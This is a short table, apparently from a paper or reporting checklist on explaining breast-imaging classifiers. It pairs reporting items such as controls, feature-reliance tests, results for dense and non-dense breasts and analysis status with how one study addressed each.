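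| Controls | Chance level, image-only filter, random weights | All three, with random weights only partly tested for integrated gradients |
| Reliance | Change in output when the marked feature is edited | Lesion filled in, compared with other regions of the breast |
| Results by group | Gaps before and after adjustment, with intervals, for each classifier | Dense and non-dense breasts |
| Status of each analysis | Planned or exploratory, and the checks left out | Exploratory analyses marked; no test of map stability or representation geometry |
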